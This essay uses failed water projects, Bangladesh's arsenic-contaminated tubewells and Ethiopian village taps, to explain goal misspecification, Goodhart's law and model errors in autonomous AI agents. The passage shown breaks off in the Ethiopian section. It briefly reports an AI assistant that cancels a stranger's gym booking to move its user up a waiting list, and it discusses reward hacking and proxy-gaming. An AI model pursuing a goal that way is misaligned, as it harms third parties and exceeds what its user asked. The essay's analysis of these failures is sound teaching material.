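# What failed water development projects teach about goal specification for autonomous agents

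## What it means to specify a goal, and how a goal can be met and still do harm

From the 1970s, the government of Bangladesh, the UN children's agency UNICEF and other organisations encouraged villagers to drink from tubewells, narrow pipes sunk into the ground with a pump on top, because the ponds and streams they had been using spread diarrhoea and cholera. The programme met its goal, and by the 1990s most rural households got their drinking water from a tubewell. But the agencies did not at first test the groundwater for arsenic. Much of it was contaminated, and drinking it for years causes skin lesions and cancers.

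The Bangladeshi wells are one of several water projects that achieved their planners' goals but still harmed people, animals or land. People now give goals to AI agents, which choose and take actions over many steps to pursue them. An agent could cause similar harm if its goal is incomplete or its picture of the world is wrong. Villagers have lived with the results of the water projects for decades, so the record of what went wrong is far longer than any for AI agents.

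A failed project, in this sense, is one that succeeded on its own terms but still did harm. Evaluators of foreign aid already judge success and harm separately. The OECD's *Evaluation Criteria* (2019), a standard that the main donor governments adopted together, defines "effectiveness" as the extent to which a project achieves its objectives, and "impact" as its significant wider effects, good or bad, intended or not. A project can therefore do well on effectiveness and badly on impact. Water projects are not harmful in general, and many do great good. A reviewer for the London School of Economics (LSE, 2024) made the same point about aid as a whole, writing that Dirk Jan Koch's book on aid's unintended consequences shows that planners can separate the likely side effects and act against each of them, though the book may at first suggest a system beyond repair.

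### The basic terms

Specifying a goal means stating what an agent or programme should achieve, precisely enough that it can act on the goal and others can judge the result. "Improve the health of this district" is a goal, but it gives a drilling crew little to act on. "Put a working pump within 500 metres of every house by next December" is a specification, because the crew can act on it and an inspector can check it. But it leaves out whether people will use the pump and what else the water contains. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, explain why machine learning also loses parts of the original goal. Human preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many edge cases unstated, but a learning algorithm needs an explicit function to maximise.

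The number of working pumps is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want, in this case health. Planners use proxies because the outcome itself is slow or expensive to observe. Manheim (2023) warns in *Building less-flawed metrics* that what is easy to measure is rarely what is important, and that some outcomes arrive too late for any measurement to capture them. An inspector can count a village's pumps in an afternoon, but a cancer caused by the drinking water may take decades to appear.

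A proxy can be useful without being exact. If every district office undercounts its pumps by a tenth, the order of the districts stays right, and a ministry that sends its drilling rigs to the districts with the fewest pumps still chooses correctly. If the errors changed the order, the ministry could send rigs to the wrong districts. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that learn from a score, counts a score as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the ranking that the true objective would give. For the water projects, a misspecified goal or measure is one that an agent can fully meet while what people wanted gets worse. For example, a contractor paid per pump might fill in a village's old open well to make room for each new pump. If the pumps break within a year, the contractor has met the target but the village has less water than before.

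A side effect is a consequence that the stated goal neither rewards nor penalises. Water that spills around a pump may form a puddle where mosquitoes breed, or it may water somebody's vegetable patch, but neither changes the count of pumps. Liming Zhu of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes a personal AI assistant that was asked to book gym classes and then to move its user up a waiting list. It moved the user up by cancelling another person's reservation. The user had not told it to do this, but the request gave no weight to the other person's place.

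A model error is a wrong or missing belief about how the world works, such as the belief that clear water is safe. It can cause harm even when the goal is right.

Model errors are especially easy to make in a social-ecological system, which consists of people and the living and physical environment they depend on. Researchers treat these as one system because each changes the other. For example, a new pump lets families plant gardens, the gardens use water, the water table falls, and the pump runs dry in the months when the gardens need it most. A test on the day of installation cannot reveal this. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, argues that AI can be counted as successful in such systems while it adds to inequality or environmental damage. The paper's example is drones that reduce the pesticide used per field. But few smallholders can get them, so the drones favour consolidation into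 large single-crop farms, which themselves depend heavily on pesticides.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, a number may track health well until people try to raise that number.

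The damage from optimizing a proxy usually comes late. According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), optimizing a proxy should improve the true objective until the correlation between them breaks down, and make things worse after that. The first pumps in a district might replace its dirtiest ponds, but a crew trying to reach a quota might put the last ones wherever drilling is cheap. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which describes theoretical problems of agents that are part of the world they act on, adds that the breakdown may not be visible at all under weak optimization. A successful pilot with ten pumps can therefore be a poor guide to how a program with ten thousand will turn out.

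*Embedded Agency* also takes up a list of four mechanisms behind the law, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had drawn up in 2018. All four are easy to picture with wells:

- Pump counts and health correlate only imperfectly, so the district with the most pumps is unlikely to be the healthiest (regressional).
- The correlation may hold for a few pumps per village and fail for hundreds, because hundreds empty the aquifer (extremal).
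- Villages with pumps may be healthier merely because they are richer, in which case new pumps in poor villages change little (causal).
- A contractor who knows that the ministry counts pumps can report pumps that do not exist (adversarial).

Only the contractor is cheating. The other failures need no bad faith from anybody.

Goodhart's law does not explain every harm that follows a successful project. The arsenic was under Bangladesh before anyone started counting wells, and a planner with no targets could also have drilled into it.

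### Wanting the wrong thing, and being wrong about the world

The mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) illustrates the distinction with a delivery drone in *Math for AI safety*. Whether the drone brings a pizza or a bomb depends on its goal. But a drone with a harmless goal can still do harm. If its map shows the customer's address in the middle of a highway, it will leave the pizza among moving cars.

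In the usual mathematical picture of a rational agent, goals and beliefs occupy separate places. The agent chooses the action *a* that gives the largest value of

Σ P(*o* | *a*) × u(*o*),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes *o*. P(*o* | *a*) is the probability that the agent assigns to an outcome if it takes the action, and u(*o*) is the value that it places on that outcome. A goal error is a mistake in u. A model error is a mistake in P.

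Suppose a village has enough money for either three shallow wells or one deep well, and only the shallow water contains arsenic. An engineer knows this from the laboratory report, but he drills the three shallow wells because his goal is to install as many wells as possible. The villagers fall ill, even though everything the engineer believes is true.

Suppose a doctor were in charge instead, and her only goal was the villagers' long-term health, but she wrongly believed that underground water is always safe. Like the engineer, she would drill three shallow wells, because three wells mean shorter walks and more water for washing, and the same people would fall ill. A planner with the doctor's goal and the engineer's knowledge would drill the deep well. An engineer with a quota who mistook the shallow ground for solid rock would also drill the deep well, but the village would be safe only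 by luck, because his mistake about the ground happened to offset the error in his goal.

Distinguishing the errors matters because they need different remedies. The doctor needs a laboratory report, but the engineer already has one and will keep drilling shallow wells until somebody changes his quota.

Nobody can tell from three shallow wells which planner drilled them. Levine notes that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a model of the world, so without further assumptions nobody can recover both from behaviour alone. For cases where the goal is known, Levine presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that choose nearly as well as possible across a wide family of altered environments. Under certain technical conditions, such an agent's choices determine an approximate causal model of whatever in the environment bears on its goal. Engineers can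 put an AI agent through altered environments of this sort, but a historian cannot rerun an irrigation scheme and has to rely on what the planners wrote down, what they measured and what others told them at the time.

*Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves that an arbitrarily small error in an agent's model can reverse its ranking of two actions. Suppose one drilling site has a 50% chance of good water and another has 49%, but the planner's model puts the second site at 51%. The planner will drill at the worse site. The model is off by two percentage points, but the chance of good water falls by only one, so a reversed ranking does not in itself mean a large loss.

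A possibility that the model leaves out is more dangerous. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem formally. An agent's model is misspecified if, for some action, even the best account of the world the agent can represent differs from the real process. More data of the same kind will not close the gap, since the agent can only use it to choose among accounts that are all wrong. The agent's own actions also determine which data it sees. A doctor who thinks only of germs will test her new wells only for germs, find none, and grow more confident. Xu and colleagues developed the theory for language models, partly to explain why a model may keep agreeing with users who are mistaken, so applying it to the doctor is an analogy, though it seems a close one.

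In real projects, a model error at the top of an organisation can become a misspecified goal for everyone below, because the choice of proxy rests on a belief. If officials adopt "free of germs" as the standard for safe water because they think germs are the only danger, they have made a model error, and the drilling crews who receive that standard as their target have a misspecified goal.

### Why an aid agency resembles an AI agent

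A development agency pursues a goal delegated by a government or donor. It sees the villages through surveys, reports and short visits, and its funders judge it by indicators such as pumps installed or households served. An AI agent is in much the same position. A developer or user gives it a goal, it sees only what its inputs contain, and it is judged by a score. Levine gives the example of a system that recommends online content. Its makers intend it to benefit users but measure success by time spent on the platform, so content that leaves people angry or addicted can score well. The main differences are that an agency consists of people, who can doubt an instruction and care about many things not written into the plan, whereas an AI agent gets its dispositions from training, works much faster and can run in thousands of copies.

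Aid agencies have long had official advice to look beyond their indicators, but the evidence suggests that they often do not. *Assessing International Development Cooperation* examined 90 terms of reference, the briefs that tell evaluators what to investigate, from Dutch aid. It found no request to consider unintended effects in 59 of them, a general request in 27, and a request naming particular effects in 4. It searched by keyword, so it may have missed requests in unusual wording. *Expect the unexpected* cites a review in which only 15% of evaluations by USAID, then the world's largest bilateral aid agency, paid attention to unintended effects. German evaluators did better, but when Rana, Koch and Diem (2025) reviewed 254 German evaluations in *Progress and pitfalls when evaluating the unintended effects of public policy*, they found a bias towards positive unintended effects and some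 types of effect that evaluators overlooked. These figures don't measure how often projects do harm, which is hard to find out from evaluations like these.

### Questions to put to each case

Six questions help to establish what happened in a project and which error was at work:

1. What was the stated goal, in the planners' own words or numbers?
2. Did the project meet it?
3. What did nobody measure?
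4. Who knew of the danger, and when?
5. How long did the harm take to show?
6. How strong is the evidence that the project caused it?

It matters who knew, because an effect can be unintended and still foreseen. Doctors, for example, prescribe drugs knowing their side effects. The OECD's guide for evaluators, *Understanding the six criteria*, likewise allows for unintended effects that planners could have foreseen. The sociologist Robert Merton examined the causes of unanticipated consequences in 1936. *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica 2015) includes among them ignorance, error and the "imperious immediacy of interests", which means that people want a result so urgently that they do not look past it. A planner who could not have known about a danger made a model error. One who knew and went ahead either judged the benefit to be worth the harm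 or had a goal in which the harm did not count.

Latency is the time between an action and the first visible sign of its harm. If a sickness takes ten years to develop, evaluators who check five years after a project cannot find anyone sick.

The evidence is hard to judge because we can't observe what would have happened without the project. Villages that get a well first may be richer, closer to a road or shorter of water than their neighbours, and a drought or a new clinic may arrive in the same year as the pump. Arsenic poisoning is easier to trace, because a laboratory can find arsenic in the water and in the patient. A claim that taps raised the birth rate, or that wells ruined a pasture, rests on comparisons between places or years, and its strength depends a good deal on how the researchers chose them.

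## Tubewells in Bangladesh: free of germs, contaminated with arsenic

Between 1966 and 1977, diarrhoea caused 26% of all deaths in Matlab, a rural district of Bangladesh where researchers record every death. Among children aged one to four, it caused 47%. As Caldwell, Caldwell and colleagues (2002) explain in *Tubewells and arsenic in Bangladesh*, the country is a crowded river delta, and nobody could keep faeces out of its ponds and streams. Governments and donors had tried to purify the ponds, immunise people against waterborne disease and design safe latrines, with little success. Around 1970 they turned to groundwater, which was free of germs and within reach of anyone with a pipe and a pump.

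### The programme and its effect on child deaths

The tubewells were five centimetres across and usually less than 200 metres deep. UNICEF began installing them with the government's Department of Public Health Engineering in the 1970s, according to Smith, Lingas and Rahman (2000) in *Contamination of drinking-water by arsenic in Bangladesh*. UNICEF reduced its support in the 1980s because private firms could supply and install millions more without its help.

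Families wanted the wells for reasons besides health. Caldwell and colleagues, who surveyed 3,780 rural households and 9,174 tubewells in early 2000, found that women valued a pump because it spared them much of the work of using surface water. Most families had water in the yard before they had electricity, gas or a telephone. Of the wells, 86% were privately owned and 95% worked.

Because families bought most of the wells themselves, the counts vary. Caldwell and colleagues give 2.5 million for the early 1990s. *Throwing the Baby out with the Drinking Water* (Buchmann, Field and colleagues, 2019) puts the number built between the 1970s and the 1990s at 8.6 million. *Toxic torts* (Atkins, Hassan and Dunn, 2006), a study of the legal aftermath, puts the total at about 12 million. By all these accounts, about 95% of rural people came to drink from the wells.

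UNICEF's target was for 80% of the population to have access to "safe" water by 2000, and in 1997 it reported having already passed it. It counted tubewells, ring-wells and taps as safe based on their type, so reported coverage could rise without anyone testing the water. The global drinking-water target later used the same method.

Whether the wells saved many children is less certain than the coverage figure. Between 1960 and 1996, deaths before age five fell from 247 to 112 per thousand births, and Atkins and colleagues credit clean water with at least part of the fall. Caldwell and colleagues are more doubtful. Immunisation, antibiotics and oral rehydration (a cheap drink of salts and sugar that prevents death from diarrhoea) all spread in the same years. Most early studies in Matlab found that people who drank from tubewells had as much cholera and diarrhoea as those who didn't, or only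 slightly less. People still bathed and washed their dishes in the ponds, and cooked with pond water.

The programme met its coverage target without good evidence that it had met its goal. Some of the best evidence that tubewells protect small children came later, from families who had stopped using them.

### How arsenic gets into the water

Hydrogeologists generally attribute the contamination to natural processes, not to factories or mines. Rivers carried sediment down from the Himalayas with arsenic stuck to the rust-like iron coatings on its grains. Floods buried the sediment in the delta along with dead plants. Microbes that feed on the plant matter use up the oxygen and then dissolve the iron coatings, which releases the arsenic into the groundwater. In 2006 the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian reported that researchers had traced the arsenic to soil near the surface, whereas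 earlier accounts had placed its source deep underground.

The risk of arsenic varies greatly with depth. Caldwell and colleagues report little danger in the first ten metres, where people dig wells by hand, or below 200 metres. Ordinary tubewells draw from the layer in between. The ponds had no arsenic problem either, so families who switched from surface water to a tubewell avoided germs but might have been exposed to arsenic.

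Groundwater in most of the delta moves slowly, and the arsenic in it stays unevenly spread, so neighbouring wells of similar depth can have very different arsenic levels. Buchmann and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of contaminated wells are within 100 metres of a clean one. A family therefore can't judge its own well from a district average and has to test it. When the British Geological Survey, a government research agency, sampled the country's groundwater in 1998, only 4% of its samples from Nawabganj district exceeded Bangladesh's arsenic limit. But an earlier study in Rajarampur, a village in that district, had found that 29% of 294 tubewells exceeded it.

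Arsenic has no taste or odour, as Columbia Mailman School of Public Health notes in *Lower Arsenic in Drinking Water Reduces Death Risk*, so nobody can detect it by drinking the water. The amounts are tiny. At Bangladesh's limit of 50 micrograms per litre, an Olympic swimming pool would contain about 125 grams of arsenic.

The illness also develops slowly. Smith and colleagues give a typical latency of about ten years for skin lesions, which are dark or pale patches on the body and hard lumps on the palms and soles. Skin cancer typically takes more than twenty years. In a region of northern Chile where the drinking water contained around 500 micrograms of arsenic per litre, deaths from internal cancers were still rising forty years after the highest exposures began. Smith and colleagues estimate that one in ten people who drink water at that concentration for a long time may eventually die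 of a cancer caused by the arsenic. If a family began drinking from a contaminated well in 1975, the first visible symptoms would thus appear around 1985 and cancers from the mid-1990s, by which time the family might have replaced the well and forgotten when they first used it.

### The missed test

The World Health Organization (WHO) set a limit for arsenic in drinking water in 1958, so the planners of the 1970s could have known that it was a poison to look for, but they had no reason to expect it in Bangladesh. UNICEF's usual defence, which Atkins and colleagues quote, is that standard groundwater tests did not then include arsenic and that nobody had found it in similar geological formations.

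The first reasons to expect arsenic in Bangladesh's tubewells came from the neighbouring Indian state of West Bengal, where researchers first suggested in 1978 that tubewells were contaminated. In 1983 K. C. Saha, a dermatologist in Calcutta, identified the first patients with arsenic lesions. By 1987 several of the patients seen there had come from Bangladesh, and that same year arsenic was detected in Bangladeshi tubewells. The news spread slowly, and tests in Nawabganj did not confirm the contamination until 1993.

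In 1992, the British Geological Survey sampled water from 150 wells in central and eastern Bangladesh, The Independent reported in *Arsenic victims get legal aid to sue scientists*. The British aid ministry paid for the survey as part of an irrigation project. The chemists tested for 31 trace elements, but not for arsenic. Their report discussed elements that might be toxic to living things, and it went to a government that relied heavily on foreign consultants for data.

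Binod Sutradhar, a carpenter with painful lumps on his hands and feet, sued the survey's parent body, the Natural Environment Research Council, in London in a test case for several hundred villagers. His lawyers argued that a competent hydrogeologist in 1992 should have known that arsenic might be present, and that if the report was not a check on drinking water, it should have made that clear. The council replied that it had never certified the water as fit to drink, that the villagers had never heard of the report, and that no reasonably experienced researcher would have tested for arsenic there without a special reason. The survey also claimed that few people knew of arsenic in such plains before a 1995 meeting in Calcutta, according to Brahic in the news service SciDev.Net.

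The High Court allowed the claim to go to trial in 2003, but the Court of Appeal stopped it in 2004 by two votes to one. In July 2006 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, agreed that the claim was hopeless. The main ground was proximity, the legal requirement that two parties have a close enough relationship for one to owe the other a duty of care. According to the summary by InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental law, the Lords held that the survey had no connection with the drinking-water programme, that nobody had asked it whether the water was safe to drink, and that its report clearly listed the elements it had tested for, which did not include arsenic.

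The Lords also saw a second obstacle. Even if the survey had owed the villagers a duty, the villagers would have had to show that it was negligent not to question "the current orthodoxy that it was unnecessary to test for arsenic" (*Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council*). A whole profession shared this model error. The orthodoxy was already out of date in 1992, because doctors in Calcutta had been treating patients with arsenic poisoning for nine years, but that knowledge had not reached the people who chose which substances to test for.

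Lord Justice Clarke, who dissented in the Court of Appeal, thought the survey should at least have considered warning readers that it had left out some hazardous elements. According to *Poisoned Wells* (2005), a legal commentary on that court's ruling, the Bangladeshi authorities took the report as a sign that the water was safe, and it was reasonable and foreseeable that they would. An official who wants to know whether the wells are safe may notice only that a long list of tests found no poison, and miss the gaps that a careful chemist would see in a list of 31 elements.

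After the ruling, the head of the research council said that ["scientists cannot be held responsible for the research they decide not to do"]. That may be right as law, since agencies might stop doing surveys if every omission could bring a lawsuit. But the practical problem remains, because UNICEF has legal immunity as part of the United Nations, and each of the other organisations could say that checking was somebody else's job.

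A test in 1992 would have come too late for people who had been drinking from the early wells since the 1970s, but it could have prevented a great deal of later exposure to arsenic. Caldwell and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of the tubewells in use in 2000 were installed after 1991. A cheap test would have been worth doing even if a planner thought arsenic was unlikely.

### How many people were exposed

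Estimates of how many people are exposed depend on the limit used. WHO's guideline has been 10 micrograms per litre since the 1990s, while Bangladesh kept the older limit of 50. The lower figure comes from a mathematical model of cancer in Taiwan, which predicts one extra case for every 1,667 people who drink water at 10 micrograms per litre for seventy years. Caldwell and colleagues call the model's assumptions somewhat controversial, since there was little direct evidence about such small doses.

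| Estimate | People above 50 µg/L | People above 10 µg/L |
|---|---|---|
| British Geological Survey, published 2000 from 1998 samples, in Caldwell and colleagues | 21 million | 42 million |
| Government of Bangladesh, published by 2008, in Buchmann and colleagues | 30 million | 70 million |
| Columbia Mailman School of Public Health, 2025 | none given | 50 million |

In Smith and colleagues' paper, the often-repeated range of 35 to 77 million is the population of regions where some wells are contaminated, including many people who drink from clean wells. Smith and colleagues still judged the disaster worse than the accidents at Bhopal and Chernobyl, and called it the largest mass poisoning of a population in history.

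### Red pumps and green pumps

The government began a campaign to test tubewells in 1999 with help from foreign donors and charities. Testers checked about five million wells, painting 1.4 million red for unsafe and 3.5 million green for safe. They urged families with red pumps to get their drinking water elsewhere. In the late 1990s fewer than 10% of Bangladeshis knew that arsenic might be a danger, and by 2004 about 80% did. Buchmann and colleagues estimate that a fifth of the population left their backyard wells for less convenient sources.

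The campaign to paint the pumps was a great success by its own measure, but the colour of the paint depended only on arsenic. A family whose pump was painted red for arsenic had water a few steps from the kitchen that was usually free of germs. The family's alternatives were a neighbour's green pump, a deep tubewell somewhere in the village, or a pond.

A deep tubewell was the best of these. *Access to safe drinking water*, an evaluation of a later programme that subsidised such wells, reports that deep aquifers are free of both arsenic and faecal contamination. But a deep well cost about $800, against $200 for a shallow one, and some villages had no deep aquifer within reach. One large project built just over 9,000 deep wells in 1,800 villages between 1998 and 2006. The national arsenic policy of 2004 made matters worse by favouring surface water over groundwater, which pointed people back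 towards the ponds. This was another model error, based on a fear that the deep aquifers were contaminated too, which Buchmann and colleagues call unfounded.

A family that fetches water from a distance stores it, and people contaminate it by dipping dirty hands and cups into the container. The family also uses less water, which is dangerous for a child already dehydrated by diarrhoea. In Araihazar, a district near Dhaka, people who switched to a safer well spent fifteen times as long getting water as before.

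Even a neighbour's green pump, marked as low in arsenic, could supply water containing germs. *Increase in Diarrheal Disease Associated with Arsenic Mitigation in Bangladesh* (2011), a study of some 60,000 episodes of childhood diarrhoea, starts from the finding that shallow wells low in arsenic are more likely to contain *E. coli*, a sign of faeces, than shallow wells high in arsenic. A likely reason is that rain and pond water wash arsenic out of the sediment and carry germs in where they seep down quickly.

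Caldwell and colleagues warned in 2002 that a return to surface water might bring a substantial rise in diarrhoea, because the old ways of keeping it clean had died out. Fewer families treated pond water with alum, which makes the dirt settle, and owners had turned many ponds over to fish farming. They wanted as little switching to surface water as possible wherever a safe tubewell was near, and thought testing every well was more urgent. In 2003 Lokuge and colleagues (cited by Buchmann and colleagues) estimated the likely increase in a household's risk of diarrhoea at 20%.

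Smith and colleagues had described the correct response to the poisoning as "clear-cut: provide arsenic-free water". Their detailed plan also called for filtering and chlorinating any surface water, and for closing the worst wells only after finding a temporary replacement, but the short version was much easier to turn into a campaign. The planners in the 1970s had not known about the arsenic, whereas the campaign's measure left out germs even though everyone in 1999 knew about them and they were the reason the wells existed.

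### What happened to young children

Buchmann and colleagues used the wide variation in arsenic levels within villages. Two neighboring families with similar incomes and the same clinic may have had different well test results in 1999 because of chance differences in geology, and only the family with the red pump had a reason to stop using it.

The researchers worked in two subdistricts of Barisal, in the south, where more than 60% of wells were contaminated. In 2007 they surveyed households about every child born to the household head, and in 2009 they returned to test the shallow tubewell closest to each house. Their final sample was 12,277 children born between 1980 and 2007, of whom 8,456 lived near a well with more than 60 micrograms of arsenic per litre. They also tested the water stored in each kitchen and found that only 1% of households were still drinking contaminated water, so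 nearly everyone with a contaminated well had switched to another source.

Their main equation, leaving out the controls, is

death = α + γ·High + δ·Exposure + β·(High × Exposure) + village effect.

High is 1 for a household with a contaminated well and 0 otherwise. Exposure is the share of a child's early life that fell after the switching campaign. The village effect removes any lasting difference between villages. β is the change in child deaths among households with contaminated wells minus the change among households with clean wells. A new clinic or a flood that affected both groups equally would not change β.

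Before the campaign, the two groups had nearly the same child mortality. Afterwards, children in households with contaminated wells were 5.2 percentage points more likely to die before their fifth birthday than expected from the comparison with the other group, an increase of 46% over the baseline of 11.1%. For deaths before the second birthday, the increase was 2.9 points, or 63%.

The increase in child deaths is fairly well established, but its size is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for deaths before age five, calculated from the standard error that Buchmann and colleagues report, runs from about 1.4 to 8.9 percentage points, or 13% to 80% of the baseline. The estimate for the first year of life, 1.9 percentage points, is not statistically significant on its own.

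The implied rise in diarrhoea deaths also suggests that the true figure is towards the lower end. Diarrhoea caused about a quarter of deaths among children under five in 2000. If switching killed children only through diarrhoea, a 46% rise in all deaths means that diarrhoea deaths would have nearly tripled, whereas Lokuge and colleagues had expected 20% more illness. At the bottom of the confidence interval, diarrhoea deaths would have risen by about half, which is easier to believe.

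Two checks support the explanation. First, households with arsenic above 100 micrograms per litre fared no worse than those just over the limit, who had received the same advice to switch. If households with more arsenic had been on a worse path for some other reason, the first group should have fared worse. Second, deep tubewells close to home seem to have prevented part of the harm. The estimated increase in deaths before the age of five was 5.4 points for children with no deep tubewell within 400 metres and 3.9 points for those with relatively many nearby (the 75th percentile). For deaths in the first year, the increase was half as large with many deep wells nearby, at 1.3 points compared with 2.6. The difference for under-fives is too imprecise to count as firm evidence once the analysis includes control variables.

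The classification of households is the weakest part of the design. The researchers did not have the 1999 test results for each house, so they inferred them from a test of the nearest well done ten years later. Classifying households by families' own reports of red paint and abandoned wells gave the same answer for only 66% of them. Random classification mistakes usually make an effect look smaller than it is, so they are unlikely to have created the result. The sample also included only households with an adolescent girl, because the survey was originally for a different study.

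The same four authors circulated a later version in September 2022, still as a working paper, under the title *The Lifesaving Benefits of Convenient Infrastructure* (Buchmann, Field and colleagues, 2022). The new title emphasized the value of a clean well close to home.

### What happened to adults

Buchmann and colleagues argued that the switch had not helped adults either. They asked household heads when their parents had died. Parents in households with contaminated wells died at about the same rate as others before 2000, but their risk of death was 27% higher after 2000. The researchers concluded that arsenic had little effect on adult deaths and that the inconvenient new water sources had shortened the lives of adults as well as children.

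Researchers from Columbia University and their partners have followed thousands of adults in Araihazar since 2000 in the Health Effects of Arsenic Longitudinal Study (HEALS). In 2010 they reported that people whose drinking water contained more than 150 micrograms of arsenic per litre died at a rate nearly 70% higher than people whose water contained less than 10. They attributed about a fifth of all deaths among participants to arsenic.

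Fen Wu, Lex van Geen and colleagues published a stronger analysis of the same cohort in the medical journal *JAMA* in November 2025, covering nearly 11,000 adults. Instead of relying only on well tests, they measured arsenic in each person's urine on entry to the study and at up to five later visits, and they recorded causes of death until 2022. Average urinary arsenic fell from 283 to 132 micrograms per gram of creatinine between 2000 and 2018, according to NIH's *Arsenic reduction linked to lower risk of death* (2025). (Creatinine is a waste product that researchers use to correct for how diluted the urine is.)

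For each fall of 200 micrograms per gram in arsenic exposure, the risk of death from chronic disease was 22% lower, with similar figures for cancer and heart disease. People whose exposure went from high to low were half as likely to die of chronic disease as people whose exposure stayed high, and about as likely as those whose exposure had always been low. People whose exposure rose had a higher risk. This suggests that stopping is worthwhile even after many years of drinking the water.

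### Why the studies disagree

In Araihazar, the clean wells happen to be concentrated in richer villages, where families have 42% more assets. Buchmann and colleagues argue that the 2010 study attributed some effects of poverty to arsenic because it did not adjust for each village's average income. That is a fair criticism of a comparison between people with clean wells and people with dirty ones.

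It has less force against the 2025 results, where the most informative comparison is among people who all started with high exposure. Wu and colleagues also adjusted for education, smoking, body mass index and socioeconomic status. Some doubt remains, because nobody assigned people at random to give up their wells. People who gave them up may have been more careful about their health, or lived in villages with more safe wells and more money. Illness could also distort the measurement, since a person who loses muscle excretes less creatinine, which raises the ratio of arsenic to creatinine even if the person drinks no more arsenic.

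The adult evidence from Barisal is weaker. The researchers obtained ages at death from only 53% of households, often by telephone, and did not know the causes. The 27% increase is barely statistically significant. More importantly, its timing does not show whether germs in the replacement water or earlier exposure to arsenic caused it. Arsenic from shallow wells sunk in the 1980s would cause many of its cancers after 2000, so deaths in the affected households could have risen then even if nobody had switched. Buchmann and colleagues checked that the two groups had not begun to diverge earlier, but that check would not rule out a disease that takes twenty years to develop.

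The results from Araihazar and Barisal still conflict. If risk falls after people stop drinking arsenic, as it seems to have done in Araihazar, older people in Barisal should have benefited somewhat by 2010. Perhaps they did, but infections from dirtier water cancelled the benefit, or perhaps ten years was too short or the data too poor to show it. The alternative water sources also differed. In Araihazar, many people could switch to a neighbour's safe well, and the authorities installed deep community wells. In Barisal, most shallow wells were unsafe, and in 2000 a village in the study had four deep wells on average.

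The HEALS evidence is better on chronic disease in adults, because it includes individual measurements, causes of death and twelve more years of follow-up. But HEALS enrolled no small children, so it cannot show what happened to them. They could well have fared differently from adults. Diarrhoea can kill a baby within days, while arsenic-related cancers take decades to appear and are the greater risk for a fifty-year-old who has drunk from the same well for twenty years.

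Arsenic does harm the young, however. *Increased Childhood Mortality and Arsenic in Drinking Water in Matlab, Bangladesh* (Rahman, Sohel and colleagues, 2013) links arsenic to higher mortality in a cohort of 58,406 people aged 5 to 18. But death is rare at those ages, and the cohort had only 185 non-accidental deaths in about 400,000 person-years. If arsenic doubled that rate, it would add about six deaths per thousand children over the years from age 5 to 18. The corresponding estimate for under-fives in Barisal is 52 extra deaths per thousand, or 14 at the low end of the interval. Arsenic in early childhood may also damage the mind, and Columbia Magazine reports that researchers think this damage is permanent. Buchmann and colleagues suspect that income distorts these studies too.

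Lokuge and colleagues estimated in 2003 that arsenic caused 0.3% of Bangladesh's total burden of disease, and diarrhoea between 7.2% and 12.1%. If a fifth of the population switched and their diarrhoea increased by 20%, diarrhoea nationally would rise by 4%, adding 0.3% to 0.5% to the total burden. On these rough figures, switching would at best have prevented as much disease as it caused. But the estimate counted only the harms of arsenic with strong causal evidence at the time, and the Araihazar results since then suggest that arsenic's true burden is much larger. The deaths in Barisal suggest that switching also did more harm than this calculation assumes. The campaign's net effect across the country is still uncertain.

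Buchmann and colleagues conclude that officials should reconsider telling families to leave shallow wells where there is no equally germ-free source nearby. A village that can get a deep well mostly avoids the trade-off between germs and arsenic, provided the well is close enough for people to use every day.

### Testing and exposure since the campaign

Painted markings on pumps soon go out of date because families in Bangladesh keep sinking new wells. In Araihazar, a team of ten local women tested all 50,000 wells in 2012 and 2013 and fixed a blue, green or red metal plate to each pump, according to an article by Lopez for the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences. Yet Pfaff, Schoenfeld and colleagues found a continuing problem when they surveyed 4,109 households in another part of the district two years after a national testing campaign. In *Reduction in exposure to arsenic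 from drinking well-water in Bangladesh* (2017), they described exposure as still very high and blamed too little testing and awareness. The villages they surveyed were next to the area where HEALS researchers regularly visit people and remind them of the danger, so the good results of that cohort may overstate what ordinary villages have achieved.

In November 2025 the HEALS researchers and the Bangladeshi government were piloting a free app named NOLKUP after the Bangla word for tubewell. It draws on more than six million well tests. Users can look up a well's arsenic level and depth and find a safer well nearby. Planners can see which communities most need new deep wells. Kazi Matin Ahmed of the University of Dhaka, one of Wu's co-authors, called for emergency action where arsenic is still worst.

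## Village taps in Ethiopia: fewer infant deaths, more births and thinner children

Two anthropologists studied new village taps in Arsi, a farming and herding region of southern Ethiopia, and traced harm to the work the taps saved, rather than to the water itself as in Bangladesh. The region gets less than 700 millimetres of rain a year and has no river that flows all year. In the dry season women walked as far as 30 kilometres for water and carried it on their backs, in loads of 20 to 25 litres that could equal half their weight.

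Between 1996 and 2000 the Hitosa Gravity Water Supply Scheme installed taps in some of the villages. One of its main aims was to save women time and physical strain by bringing clean water within about 500 metres. Gibson and Mace (2006), in *An Energy-Saving Development Initiative Increases Birth Rate and Childhood Malnutrition*, report that the time women spent carrying water in the driest months fell from around three hours a day to 15 minutes, so by that measure the scheme succeeded. They also found that infants in the tap villages were less likely to die, that women had more babies, and that young children were smaller for their age than those in villages without taps.

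### The survey and its results

Gibson and Mace compared eight villages of similar size, altitude, ethnicity and religion, some with taps and some without. Between 1999 and 2003 they surveyed all 1,976 households and took birth histories from 1,548 women of reproductive age. Each woman dated the births and deaths of the previous six years to the month, using a calendar of local events, so the histories covered the time before and after the taps were installed. In 2003 the researchers weighed and measured 682 children under 15 and 264 women, but in only four villages, two with taps and two without.

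They expressed the effects on births and deaths as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 2 women in 100 give birth in a month, the odds are 2 to 98. An odds ratio of 2 would mean that taps doubled those odds, to about 4 births per 100 women, and a ratio of 1 would mean that taps made no difference.

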